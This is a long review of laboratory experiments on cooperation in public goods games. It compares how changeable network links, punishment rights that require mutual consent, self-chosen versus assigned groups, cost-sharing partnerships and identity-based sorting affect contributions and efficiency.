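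More frequent updating of links could even reduce cooperation. Gallo and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which cooperation was highest at an intermediate rate of updating. At high rates, defectors created new links to cooperators as quickly as cooperators could cut the old ones. Wang and colleagues prevented this by requiring consent for new links, which may be why they found no drop in cooperation at high rates.

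Other ways of changing partners can also fail to raise cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid and play with their neighbours. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but soon dissolved, because those at the edges grew tired of being exploited. Moving away from a defector helps less when players can't stop another from moving in.

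*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) reports high, stable cooperation on fixed networks when the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost was larger than the number of neighbours a player had. In Rand and colleagues' 2011 game, the benefit was twice the cost and players began with about four neighbours, so by this rule cooperation should have declined when links were fixed. Updating links quickly might increase cooperation much less in a game where fixed links already sustain it.

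### Is it enough to be able to change links?

Rand and colleagues credit frequent updating of links with keeping cooperation high, while Solimine and Boosey conclude that changing links is not enough to sustain efficient outcomes in the long term.

Both results can be right because the two experiments gave players different information. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, players saw what each neighbour had just done, and anyone deciding about a link learned the other person's last action. Players had this information at both updating speeds, so the comparison shows the effect of faster updating when people have it. Players in Solimine and Boosey's baseline were just as free to drop free riders but couldn't identify them.

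Information about others' behaviour is not always enough to sustain sharing. When Solimine and Boosey told players which others had shared with them, players shared more, but sharing still declined over time. Knowing which round was the last is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, since Wang and colleagues' groups also knew when the game would end and kept cooperating until shortly before.

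What a link does probably matters more. In Rand and colleagues' game, even a selfish player wants to keep a cooperating neighbour, because she earns nothing from him without the link. In the generalised VCM, she saves money by dropping him and can keep receiving his tokens until he reacts. If she loses a partner, she can't look up strangers' records to find a replacement, unlike Wang and colleagues' players. Gallo and Yan's results suggest that such limited knowledge can be a serious handicap.

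Melamed and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, ran the experiment that comes closest to separating the effects of changeable links from those of information. They compared fixed and changeable networks with different amounts of information about reputations, with 2,675 participants in all. Reputations affected whom people chose as partners, but only the ability to change links affected how much they cooperated. This result seems at first to favour Rand and colleagues.

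This is hard to reconcile with Gallo and Yan's finding that visible records nearly doubled cooperation. Reputations show a player how someone has treated other people. If players without that information still learned how each current partner had treated them, as is usual in such games, they could drop defectors and try someone else. The conflict with Solimine and Boosey's finding is smaller, because their baseline players could not do this.

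Such trial and error may not work for everyone. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) classified participants as prosocial or egoistic, then gave them no information about potential partners' past behaviour. Changeable links increased cooperation only among the prosocial participants. The threat of losing partners was apparently not enough to make egoists cooperate when strangers couldn't see their records.

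The ability to treat partners differently may matter as much as the ability to leave them. According to a Northwestern University summary of the 2018 experiment, people on fixed networks cooperated as much as those on changeable ones if they could make a separate choice for each partner. But in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) found more cooperation when people could break links, even though everyone played a separate game with each partner. These results conflict on whether the option to leave increases cooperation once players can defect against one partner alone. In the generalised VCM, players choose their recipients but can never stop someone from sharing with them, so leaving a partner is the same as refusing to give to him.

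## Links that expose people to punishment

In the repeated games, cutting a link hurts a defector because he loses a partner. In the following experiments, every contribution benefits the whole group, as in the standard VCM, and links determine only who can fine whom. A free rider who cuts his links therefore escapes fines without losing any benefit from the public good.

### Paying to fine free riders

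Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a punishment stage to the VCM. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. After seeing each other's contributions, players could assign one another punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

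Average contributions in fixed groups were 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without. In groups that changed every round, they were 11.5 and 3.7, so people punished even when only strangers would benefit from a free rider's better behaviour. By the same backward reasoning as in the standard game, selfish players would never pay to punish, and the punishment stage would not affect contributions. Players saw individual contributions only in the version with punishment, but two additional sessions suggest that this information alone made no difference.

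### When the experimenter decides who can punish whom

Everyone in those groups could punish everyone else. Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2014), in *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, tested what happens when some members of a group are out of reach. Groups of four played 20 rounds with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each player received six more tokens for the punishment stage and could spend up to two of them on each person she was able to punish. Each token she spent took three from the target. Everyone saw all contributions and fines. These are the averages per group and round:

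| Who could punish each other | Groups | Contributions, out of 40 | Tokens spent on punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 12.5 | None | 71.5 |
| Everyone | 17 | 26.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| Members of two separate pairs | 14 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 68.4 |
| Three players, but not the fourth | 15 | 19.9 | 2.3 | 66.8 |

Players contributed significantly more than they did without punishment when all of them, or three of them, could punish each other, but not when they could punish only within pairs. In a pair, a player who contributes nothing instead of all 10 tokens gains 6, which is exactly the most her partner can take from her. The threat of punishment therefore works only if the partner is willing to spend the maximum on it.

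Leibbrandt and colleagues also let players in pairs spend all six tokens on punishing their partner. A player could then lose as much as in a group where everyone could punish her, but contributions rose only to 16.9, not a significant increase. The number of potential punishers seems to matter more than the maximum fine, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to punish.

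Punishment did not raise earnings in any of these networks. Each contributed token creates 0.6 tokens for the group, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. A token of punishment therefore has to raise contributions by almost seven tokens to offset this loss. Even when everyone could punish everyone, it raised them by only about five.

The player whom nobody could punish contributed less than the other three (3.9 tokens compared with 5.9) and earned more (20.8 compared with 16.0). These figures include 11 groups with a higher maximum fine. The other three did not contribute significantly less than people in groups where everyone could punish everyone.

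A member exempt from punishment seems to have lowered contributions more in the experiment reported in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010). The experiment placed 264 students in eight different networks and reshuffled the groups after every round. In one network, the four players formed a one-way circle in which each could punish one person and be punished by another. They contributed 60% of their tokens on average. In another, three players formed such a circle and the fourth could neither punish nor be punished. The three contributed only 38%, although each still had one target and one potential punisher.

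The difference may come from what players could see. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, players saw the group's total contribution, but they saw individual contributions only from people they could punish. The three players in the circle may therefore have suspected the fourth of free riding, although the fourth gave about as much as they did.

Carpenter and colleagues found that players contributed about five tokens more, out of 25, in networks where a chain of links led from every player to every other. Allowing everyone to punish everyone did not raise contributions significantly above those in the other networks of this kind. It did make individual fines smaller, perhaps because players could not agree on how to share the task of punishing.

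Free riders were also more likely to face punishment when links ran only one way, perhaps because their punishers did not have to fear revenge. Boosey and Isaac (2016), in *Asymmetric network monitoring and punishment in public goods experiments*, studied an asymmetric network in which one player had only one potential punisher. They report that this player contributed less than the others and retaliated more often against earlier punishment, which deterred the punisher from imposing heavier fines.

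### When both people have to agree

The players in these networks could not choose their positions. In *Three Essays in Experimental and Network Economics*, McMahan (2021) let people choose whom they could punish, but only if they agreed to let those people punish them too.

In the experiment, 192 students took part online, in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. Players knew only that there would be 15 to 25 rounds. At the start of each round, a player could propose a link to any of the other three, and a link formed only if both people proposed it. Players then played a standard VCM with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Finally, they could punish the people they were linked to, at the same prices and limits as in Leibbrandt and colleagues' main experiment.

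Each link paid both of the players it connected 0, 2 or 4 tokens per round, depending on the version of the experiment. The payment represents the other benefits of a relationship, such as trade between two countries, which also lets them impose sanctions on each other. Two control conditions had no linking stage. Nobody could punish in one, and everyone could punish everyone else in the other.

Selfish players would never punish, so they would contribute nothing and accept every link that paid. But a free rider who expects punishment might refuse even the highest payment, because a partner who spends the maximum takes 6 tokens from him. The averages per group and round were:

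| Condition | Contributions, out of 40 | Links, out of 6 | Tokens lost through punishment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 12.08 | None | None | 47.25 |
| Links pay 0 | 10.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 45.59 |
| Links pay 2 | 14.87 | 3.10 | 3.38 | 45.55 |
| Links pay 4 | 14.99 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 45.15 |
| Everyone can punish | 17.51 | 6 (imposed) | 8.38 | 42.13 |

Efficiency here is the group's earnings from the VCM minus its losses from punishment, including what the punishers spent. Without punishment, it would be 40 if nobody contributed and 64 if everyone contributed everything.

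Without payment, people formed about one in nine of the possible links. A payment of 2 tokens raised this to about half, a highly significant increase, and the further increase at 4 tokens was marginally significant (p = 0.058).

The effect on contributions is much less certain. Contributions were significantly higher when everyone could punish than when nobody could (p = 0.035) or when links paid nothing (p = 0.018). No other difference was significant. Groups with paid links contributed almost 3 tokens more than groups without punishment, but the p-values for these two comparisons are 0.42 and 0.41. A rough calculation from McMahan's figures gives each difference a 95% confidence interval of about 4 tokens fewer to 10 tokens more. Paid links could therefore have had no effect on contributions, or have raised them as much as letting everyone punish did.

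Each condition had only nine or ten groups. McMahan calculated in advance that the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 5.5 tokens, about twice the difference it found for paid links. Full punishment also raised contributions by only 5.4 tokens, compared with 13.5 in Leibbrandt and colleagues' nearly identical game, so there was little room for a partial network to show a benefit.

Contributions also varied widely between groups. In the last round, three groups at each of the two positive payments contributed more than half of their tokens, compared with one group in the condition without punishment. Some groups with paid links came close to full contribution while others contributed less than average, which is one reason the margins of error are wide.

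None of the conditions with punishment was more efficient than the one without it. The 3 additional tokens contributed with paid links created less than 2 tokens of value, while punishment destroyed more than 3. Only the efficiency loss under full punishment, compared with no punishment, came close to significance (p = 0.08).

These figures exclude the link payments, which came to about 12 tokens per group per round at the lower rate and 37 at the higher rate. If the payments represent real benefits of a relationship, such as gains from trade, they belong in the total, and the groups with links were far better off than the table shows. They don't belong in the total if a government or an employer has to pay people to form the links, because the payments then only transfer money.

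### Who escapes

If one person refuses all links, the group can form at most three of its six possible links. This is the same network that Leibbrandt and colleagues imposed when they put one player out of reach, except that here the exempt person chose to be exempt. The people most likely to refuse all links are those whose behaviour punishment would have to change.

Links often ended after punishment. McMahan's main regression on broken links probably exaggerates this, because it includes pairs who had no link to break and so could not have punished each other. In a second regression, which controls for whether the pair was linked in the previous round, each token spent on punishment made a link in the next round 16 percentage points less likely when links paid 2 tokens and 14 points less likely when they paid 4.

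The regressions do not show which of the two people withdrew. The punished player has the more obvious motive, but the punisher might have feared revenge, or wanted to punish the other person further by ending the link payment, even though she would lose the same payment herself.

Before the main game in McMahan's experiment, people stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by others. About 18% were free riders, who said they would give nothing whatever others gave. In the main game, free riders contributed zero more often when links were voluntary than in either control condition. When links paid 2 tokens, links between free riders and conditional cooperators were especially likely to break. When links paid 4 tokens, free riders were relatively likely to be linked to conditional cooperators, as one would expect if the higher payment made up for the risk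 of punishment.

People who had just been fined did not contribute more in the next round, and in two of the three versions with links they contributed significantly less. People with more links tended to contribute more, which McMahan interprets as an effect of the threat of punishment. But people who intend to contribute have less to fear from a link, so they may accept more links.

Groups that formed no links despite the payment contributed about 7 tokens less than groups in the control condition without punishment, although nobody could punish in either case. Refusing paid links is very unlikely to have caused all of this gap. These groups probably contained more free riders or had already stopped trusting each other.

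The freedom to refuse links reduced losses from punishment. Groups with paid links lost less than half as much as groups in which everyone could punish, although these differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.053 and 0.071). Fewer links explain only part of the reduction, because the loss per link was also lower, at 0.8 tokens when links paid 4 tokens compared with 1.4 under full punishment. This suggests that people mostly stayed linked to those they had little reason to punish.

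It is less clear that voluntary links prevent feuds. Under full punishment, players imposed heavier fines on people who had fined them in the previous round. McMahan found no significant retaliation when links paid 0 or 2 tokens, but when they paid 4, the estimate of retaliation was slightly larger than under full punishment, though less precise. Two hostile players who keep a link for the money can still fine each other.

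Some people may have formed links in order to punish. When links paid 4 tokens, players spent about half a token more on punishing someone if their link was new that round. The same pattern appears when links paid 2 tokens, but in that case it disappears when McMahan accounts for lasting differences between players.

### Paying for the right to punish

Free riders can escape punishment when links require mutual consent. Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues (2016) removed this requirement in *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games*. Before contributing, each player decided alone whether to acquire the right to punish the others. A player who declined could not punish anyone, but players who had acquired the right could still punish her.

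Ramalingam and colleagues found that individuals acting on their own could punish enough to raise cooperation, but that the result depended on whether they had to pay for the right to punish. According to McMahan, fewer people acquired the right as its price rose, and contributions were lower than when it was free. Some people still paid for it, whereas McMahan's participants rarely formed links that cost nothing.

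McMahan's participants may still have wanted to punish. Without any payment, they proposed an average of 3.6 of the 12 links that a group of four can propose. If a proposal alone had let the proposer punish, each group would have had 3.6 opportunities to punish per round. Because both people had to agree to a link, which then gave each of them one opportunity, the group had only 1.3. Players might also have proposed more links if doing so had not exposed them to punishment in return.

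McMahan suggests testing such one-way links, which would stop low contributors from opting out. The links would also remove the protection generous players now have, since people sometimes punish high contributors as well as free riders.

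## Sorting into groups and the effect of having chosen

Participants in McMahan's experiment seem to have sorted themselves to some extent, and such sorting makes experiments with voluntary links hard to interpret. Cooperators who choose their partners may contribute more because they have found one another, or because they feel committed to a group they chose.

A manager forming teams can put the cooperative people together herself if sorting matters, but has to let them pick their colleagues if choice matters. There is some reason to expect an effect of choice. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc note in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (2019), a survey of 62 papers, that people often cooperate more under a rule they have chosen than under the same rule imposed by an experimenter.

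### The same kinds of people, chosen or assigned

To separate the effect of having chosen from that of sorting, an experiment can compare groups of equally cooperative people, some formed by their members and others by the experimenter. Any remaining difference in contributions would then come from having chosen. This is a better test than comparing self-chosen groups with random ones, which can't separate the two effects because cooperators in random groups meet more free riders.

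A fair comparison of chosen and assigned groups also requires that both have the same information about their members. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel in which some groups of three learned whether each member was selfish or a conditional cooperator. The information raised contributions only in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. People who have chosen each other often know what kind of group they are in, so they could contribute more than an assigned group that doesn't know, even if choice itself had no effect.

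Guido, Romaniuc and Putterman (2025), in *A comparison of endogenous and exogenous group formation to increase cooperation*, compared groups of like-minded people who had chosen each other with similar groups that had been assigned. They expected self-chosen groups of cooperators to do better because their members had the right to decide. The results did not support this. One result can't rule out a modest effect, but this comparison tests the effect of choosing more directly than any comparison with random groups.

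Sorting can raise contributions even when participants don't choose their groups. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social learning and voluntary cooperation among like-minded people*, had people play a single round in groups of three with an MPCR of 0.6. They then put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on, and told everyone how they had formed the groups. According to Guido and colleagues' survey, contributions over the next ten rounds averaged 13.9 tokens, compared with 9.5 in randomly formed groups. The most cooperative third of participants gave 18.4 tokens when sorted and 14.1 in random groups.

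Sorting can raise contributions even when participants don't know about it. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe regrouped participants after every round by how much they had just contributed, without telling them. Contributions were higher than in random groups and fell more slowly.

### Contributing in order to be chosen

As in the repeated games, the hope of attracting or keeping good partners can give even selfish people a reason to contribute.

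In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) let people say whom they wanted as partners and used these preferences to form groups. Contributions and efficiency rose, and contributions were perfectly sorted by the order in which groups formed. But people seem to have been generous from the start. In Guido and colleagues' data, 89% of these participants contributed more than half of their tokens in the first round, before anyone had a record to be judged on, compared with an average of 69% across the 12 experiments in the data. Some of the difference may come from recruiting different people, but we would expect it if people were trying to make a good impression.

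*Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2013) gives a similar account of earlier findings on partner choice, in which cooperators sort themselves, while selfish players imitate them for a time to get good partners and then defect near the end.

An experiment by Nosenzo and Tufano, also in the survey, separates self-selection from the threat of losing a partner. Pairs of people played a public goods game once. In one version, they decided beforehand whether to play or take a safe payment, so cooperators could select themselves into the game. Contributions were no higher than when everyone had to play. Most people chose to play, so there was little sorting, but making the safe payment more attractive did not raise contributions either. In another version, players chose their contributions first and either could then withdraw, leaving both with the safe payment, and contributions more than doubled.

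The threat of rejection also helps to explain the results of Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), who let twelve people move between groups for 20 rounds. Contributions were highest when a majority of a group's members had to approve each newcomer after seeing the applicant's last five contributions. Low contributors who had been turned away gave more until a group accepted them. When people needed permission to leave, contributions fell early, partly because those who had to stay retaliated by giving less.

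Charness and Yang (2014) gave groups even more freedom. Nine people began in three groups of three and could later leave their group, expel members or merge with another group. They contributed more than people in fixed groups of three, six or nine. Neither experiment compared self-chosen groups with assigned groups of equally cooperative people, so the results don't separate the effects of sorting and the fear of exclusion from any effect of choice itself.

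### How well people sort themselves

Cooperators who can choose their groups still have trouble keeping free riders out. In an early experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, people could pay to switch groups or start a new one. Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, many of them free riders, and contributions then fell. The cooperators left to start again elsewhere, and the free riders followed them.

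An entry cost that only cooperators are willing to bear can keep free riders out of a group. Brekke and colleagues let people choose between two types of group. In one, each member received a fixed bonus, and in the other, the same bonus went to the Red Cross. Anyone could join a charitable group but had to give up the bonus to do so. People who had contributed more in an earlier game tended to choose the charitable groups, where contributions stayed high. Contributions in the other groups declined as usual.

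Guido and colleagues also pooled data on 1,164 people from 12 experiments. In seven of these, people had some choice of group. In the other five, the experimenters sorted them, mostly by how cooperative they had been. Average contributions were 56% of the endowment in the self-chosen groups and 60% in the assigned ones, which was not a significant difference. In their simplest regression, which allows for differences between experiments, the estimated difference was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

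Their explanation is that self-chosen groups were no better sorted. A cooperator, defined as someone who gave more than half her tokens in the first round, was about equally likely to be in a mostly cooperative group under either method. This measure is crude. About 68% of people counted as cooperators, so a cooperator placed at random in a group of four would be in a mostly cooperative group around three quarters of the time, and good sorting can't improve much on that. The experiments also differed in length, group size and rules, so the pooled data provide weaker evidence about choice than a single experiment that assigns people to both kinds of group.

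In self-chosen groups, contributions were 57 percentage points higher when members could punish each other, compared with an insignificant 7 points in assigned groups. But only one of the experiments with assigned groups allowed punishment. In the three experiments that combined punishment with choice, people could choose between groups with and without it. Much of the difference comes from who joined, because cooperators tended to prefer the groups with punishment, while free riders avoided them.

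### Partnerships that share the cost

A group can also divide into people who accept a commitment and people who don't, while everyone still benefits from the public good. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, using groups of four that they reshuffled after each of 12 rounds. Each player had 25 tokens and could contribute between 5 and 20, at an MPCR of 0.4. Before contributing, players could join a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally.

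With two partners, each contributed token costs the contributor 0.5 and returns 0.4, so a selfish partner gives the minimum. With three partners, a token costs her only 0.33, so she gives the maximum. If three selfish players form a partnership and the fourth stays out, the partners earn 31 each and the outsider earns 46. Without a partnership, everyone earns 28. Each partner wants to stay in, because the others would stop contributing if she left, but everyone would rather be the outsider. Players chose in turn whether to join, so in theory the first should refuse and leave the other three to form the partnership.

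In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 48 participants, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2024) report that people were willing to join in 54% of the situations they might face, compared with a predicted one third. Even in first position, people chose to join in 62% of decisions. The next table shows how much players then gave on average. The earnings are calculated from these averages and do not appear in the paper.

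| Partners in the group | Predicted giving by partners | Actual giving by partners | Actual giving by outsiders | Partner earns | Outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8.1 | | 29.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 28.3 | 35.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 16.0 | 6.5 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.1 | | 34.1 | |

Partners gave about twice as much as outsiders, even in partnerships of two, where selfish players would have given the minimum. But these pairs earned slightly less than people in groups without a partnership, and in partnerships of three most of the gain went to the outsider. Average contributions stayed at around 47% of the endowment over the 12 rounds instead of declining. The average was this high partly because everyone had to give at least 20%.

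The 2025 version helps to show whether choosing to join made people more generous. 88 people chose whether to join, 72 were randomly assigned to join or stay out, and another 72 played without partnerships. Compared with voluntary partnerships, contributions were 2.9 tokens lower without partnerships and 0.4 tokens higher with random ones. The 0.4-token difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 2 tokens. The benefit therefore seems to come from sharing the cost, whether partnerships are voluntary or random.

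In groups with two partners, partners gave 4.3 tokens more than outsiders when people chose whether to join. The gap was 1.9 tokens smaller when they had no choice. The estimates suggest that choice widened the gap mainly because outsiders gave less when they had chosen to stay out, while partners gave about the same in both cases. People who were more willing to join in the first round also gave more throughout, so voluntary partnerships partly reflect who was already generous.

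These results may not carry over to larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that groups that could set up institutions to enforce cooperation almost never did so when they had eight or twelve members instead of four.

### Choosing people like oneself

People don't always sort by how cooperative others are. In *Social Identity in Network Formation*, Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024) divided 384 participants into societies of 12, each with two identity groups of six based on which of two Bach pieces people preferred. Members of each group could chat online for ten minutes to strengthen their bond.

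Each society then played 25 rounds of a public goods game with mutual links. Players could see the last contribution of anyone they were already linked to, but only the identity of someone they were considering linking to. Because of congestion, earnings were generally highest with five neighbours.

In half of the societies, everyone started with two neighbours from their own identity group, and in the rest, everyone started with two from the other group. Chen and colleagues also varied mobility, the chance that a given pair could change their relationship in a round. The table shows how often people offered a link when they could, and the share of their neighbours who had the same identity in rounds 6 to 25.

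| First neighbours | Mobility | Offers to own group | Offers to other group | Neighbours from own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 30% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Own group | 80% | 40% | 34% | 61% |
| Other group | 30% | 50% | 44% | 45% |
| Other group | 80% | 37% | 31% | 49% |

People favoured their own group in all four conditions, although less so over time. If they had ignored identity, about 45% of their neighbours would have come from their own group, since 5 of the 11 other players belonged to it. Only the societies that started out segregated and had high mobility ended up far above this level.

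The starting network had a lasting effect. Societies that began segregated had about 8 percentage points more same-identity links in rounds 6 to 25, and the difference was no smaller in the last eight rounds. People made most of the changes to their networks early.

Greater mobility raised the share of same-identity links by about 7 percentage points, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to mix the groups by giving people more contact with each other. People were more likely to drop neighbours from the other identity group when mobility was high. When it was low, identity made no significant difference to whom they dropped, but they were more likely to drop low contributors. Chen and colleagues suggest that people feared getting stuck with a free rider. At 30% mobility, someone who passed up a chance to drop a neighbour waited 3.3 rounds on average for the next one, compared with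 1.25 rounds at 80%.

Identity mattered significantly more to people when mobility was high, but the difference between mobility conditions in how people responded to low contributions fell just short of significance. The effect of mobility on segregation also looked somewhat larger than it was because, by chance, the software made different pairs changeable in different conditions.

Segregation did not noticeably reduce earnings, which were similar in all four conditions. But the design made it unusually easy to segregate without losing earnings. Each identity group had six members, so everyone could have the ideal five neighbours without linking to anyone from the other group. In a society with ten people of one identity and two of the other, linking only within one's own group would leave each member of the minority with one potential neighbour.

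### Who is left out, and whether the total rises

Sorting by itself only redistributes earnings in the standard game. Suppose eight people each have 20 tokens and play in groups of four at an MPCR of 0.4. Four always contribute everything and four never contribute. If each group has two of each type, contributors earn 16 tokens each and free riders earn 36. If the contributors are all in one group, they earn 32 each and the free riders earn 20. The eight players earn 208 tokens in total either way.

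The total rises only if sorting changes what people contribute. In Gächter and Thöni's experiment, sorting raised average contributions by 4.4 tokens. Each token contributed added 0.8 tokens to the total earnings of a group of three, so the increase was worth about 3.5 tokens per person per round, excluding any punishment costs. The groups of free riders did better than the simple example suggests because they cooperated for strategic reasons before their contributions collapsed.

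But putting the best people together can also prevent them from influencing others. Ones and Putterman (2004), in *The Ecology of Collective Action*, found that total efficiency can be higher when less cooperative people are in groups with people who punish free riding. A manager who puts all of these punishers in one team may get an excellent team but make the organisation as a whole worse.

Excluding people also reduces earnings when the good doesn't get crowded. In Ahn, Isaac and Salmon's 2008 experiment, everyone would have earned the most in a single group of 12. Voting on newcomers raised contributions but kept groups small, so average earnings were lower than with free entry. In a follow-up with congestion, the same rule raised total earnings. The generalised VCM under pure congestion falls between these two cases, since sharing with fewer people doesn't reduce the group's earnings.

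People left out of a group lose less if they can come back. In Charness and Yang's experiment, participants could rejoin after being expelled, and some who had contributed little at first became productive members of successful groups. When larger groups were always more efficient, participants often formed a single group of all nine people. When there was no further gain beyond four members, groups averaged about four, and participants left or expelled others more often.

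Free riders may also follow cooperators into groups with stricter rules. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, only a third of people initially chose a group whose members could punish and reward each other. Many others moved there after contributions in the other group collapsed, and even former free riders began to contribute fully. In the pooled data, too, people who had given little in the first round contributed about half of their endowment more in self-chosen groups with punishment. They gave up free riding when they joined the cooperators, but they earned more than they would have in a group where nobody contributed.
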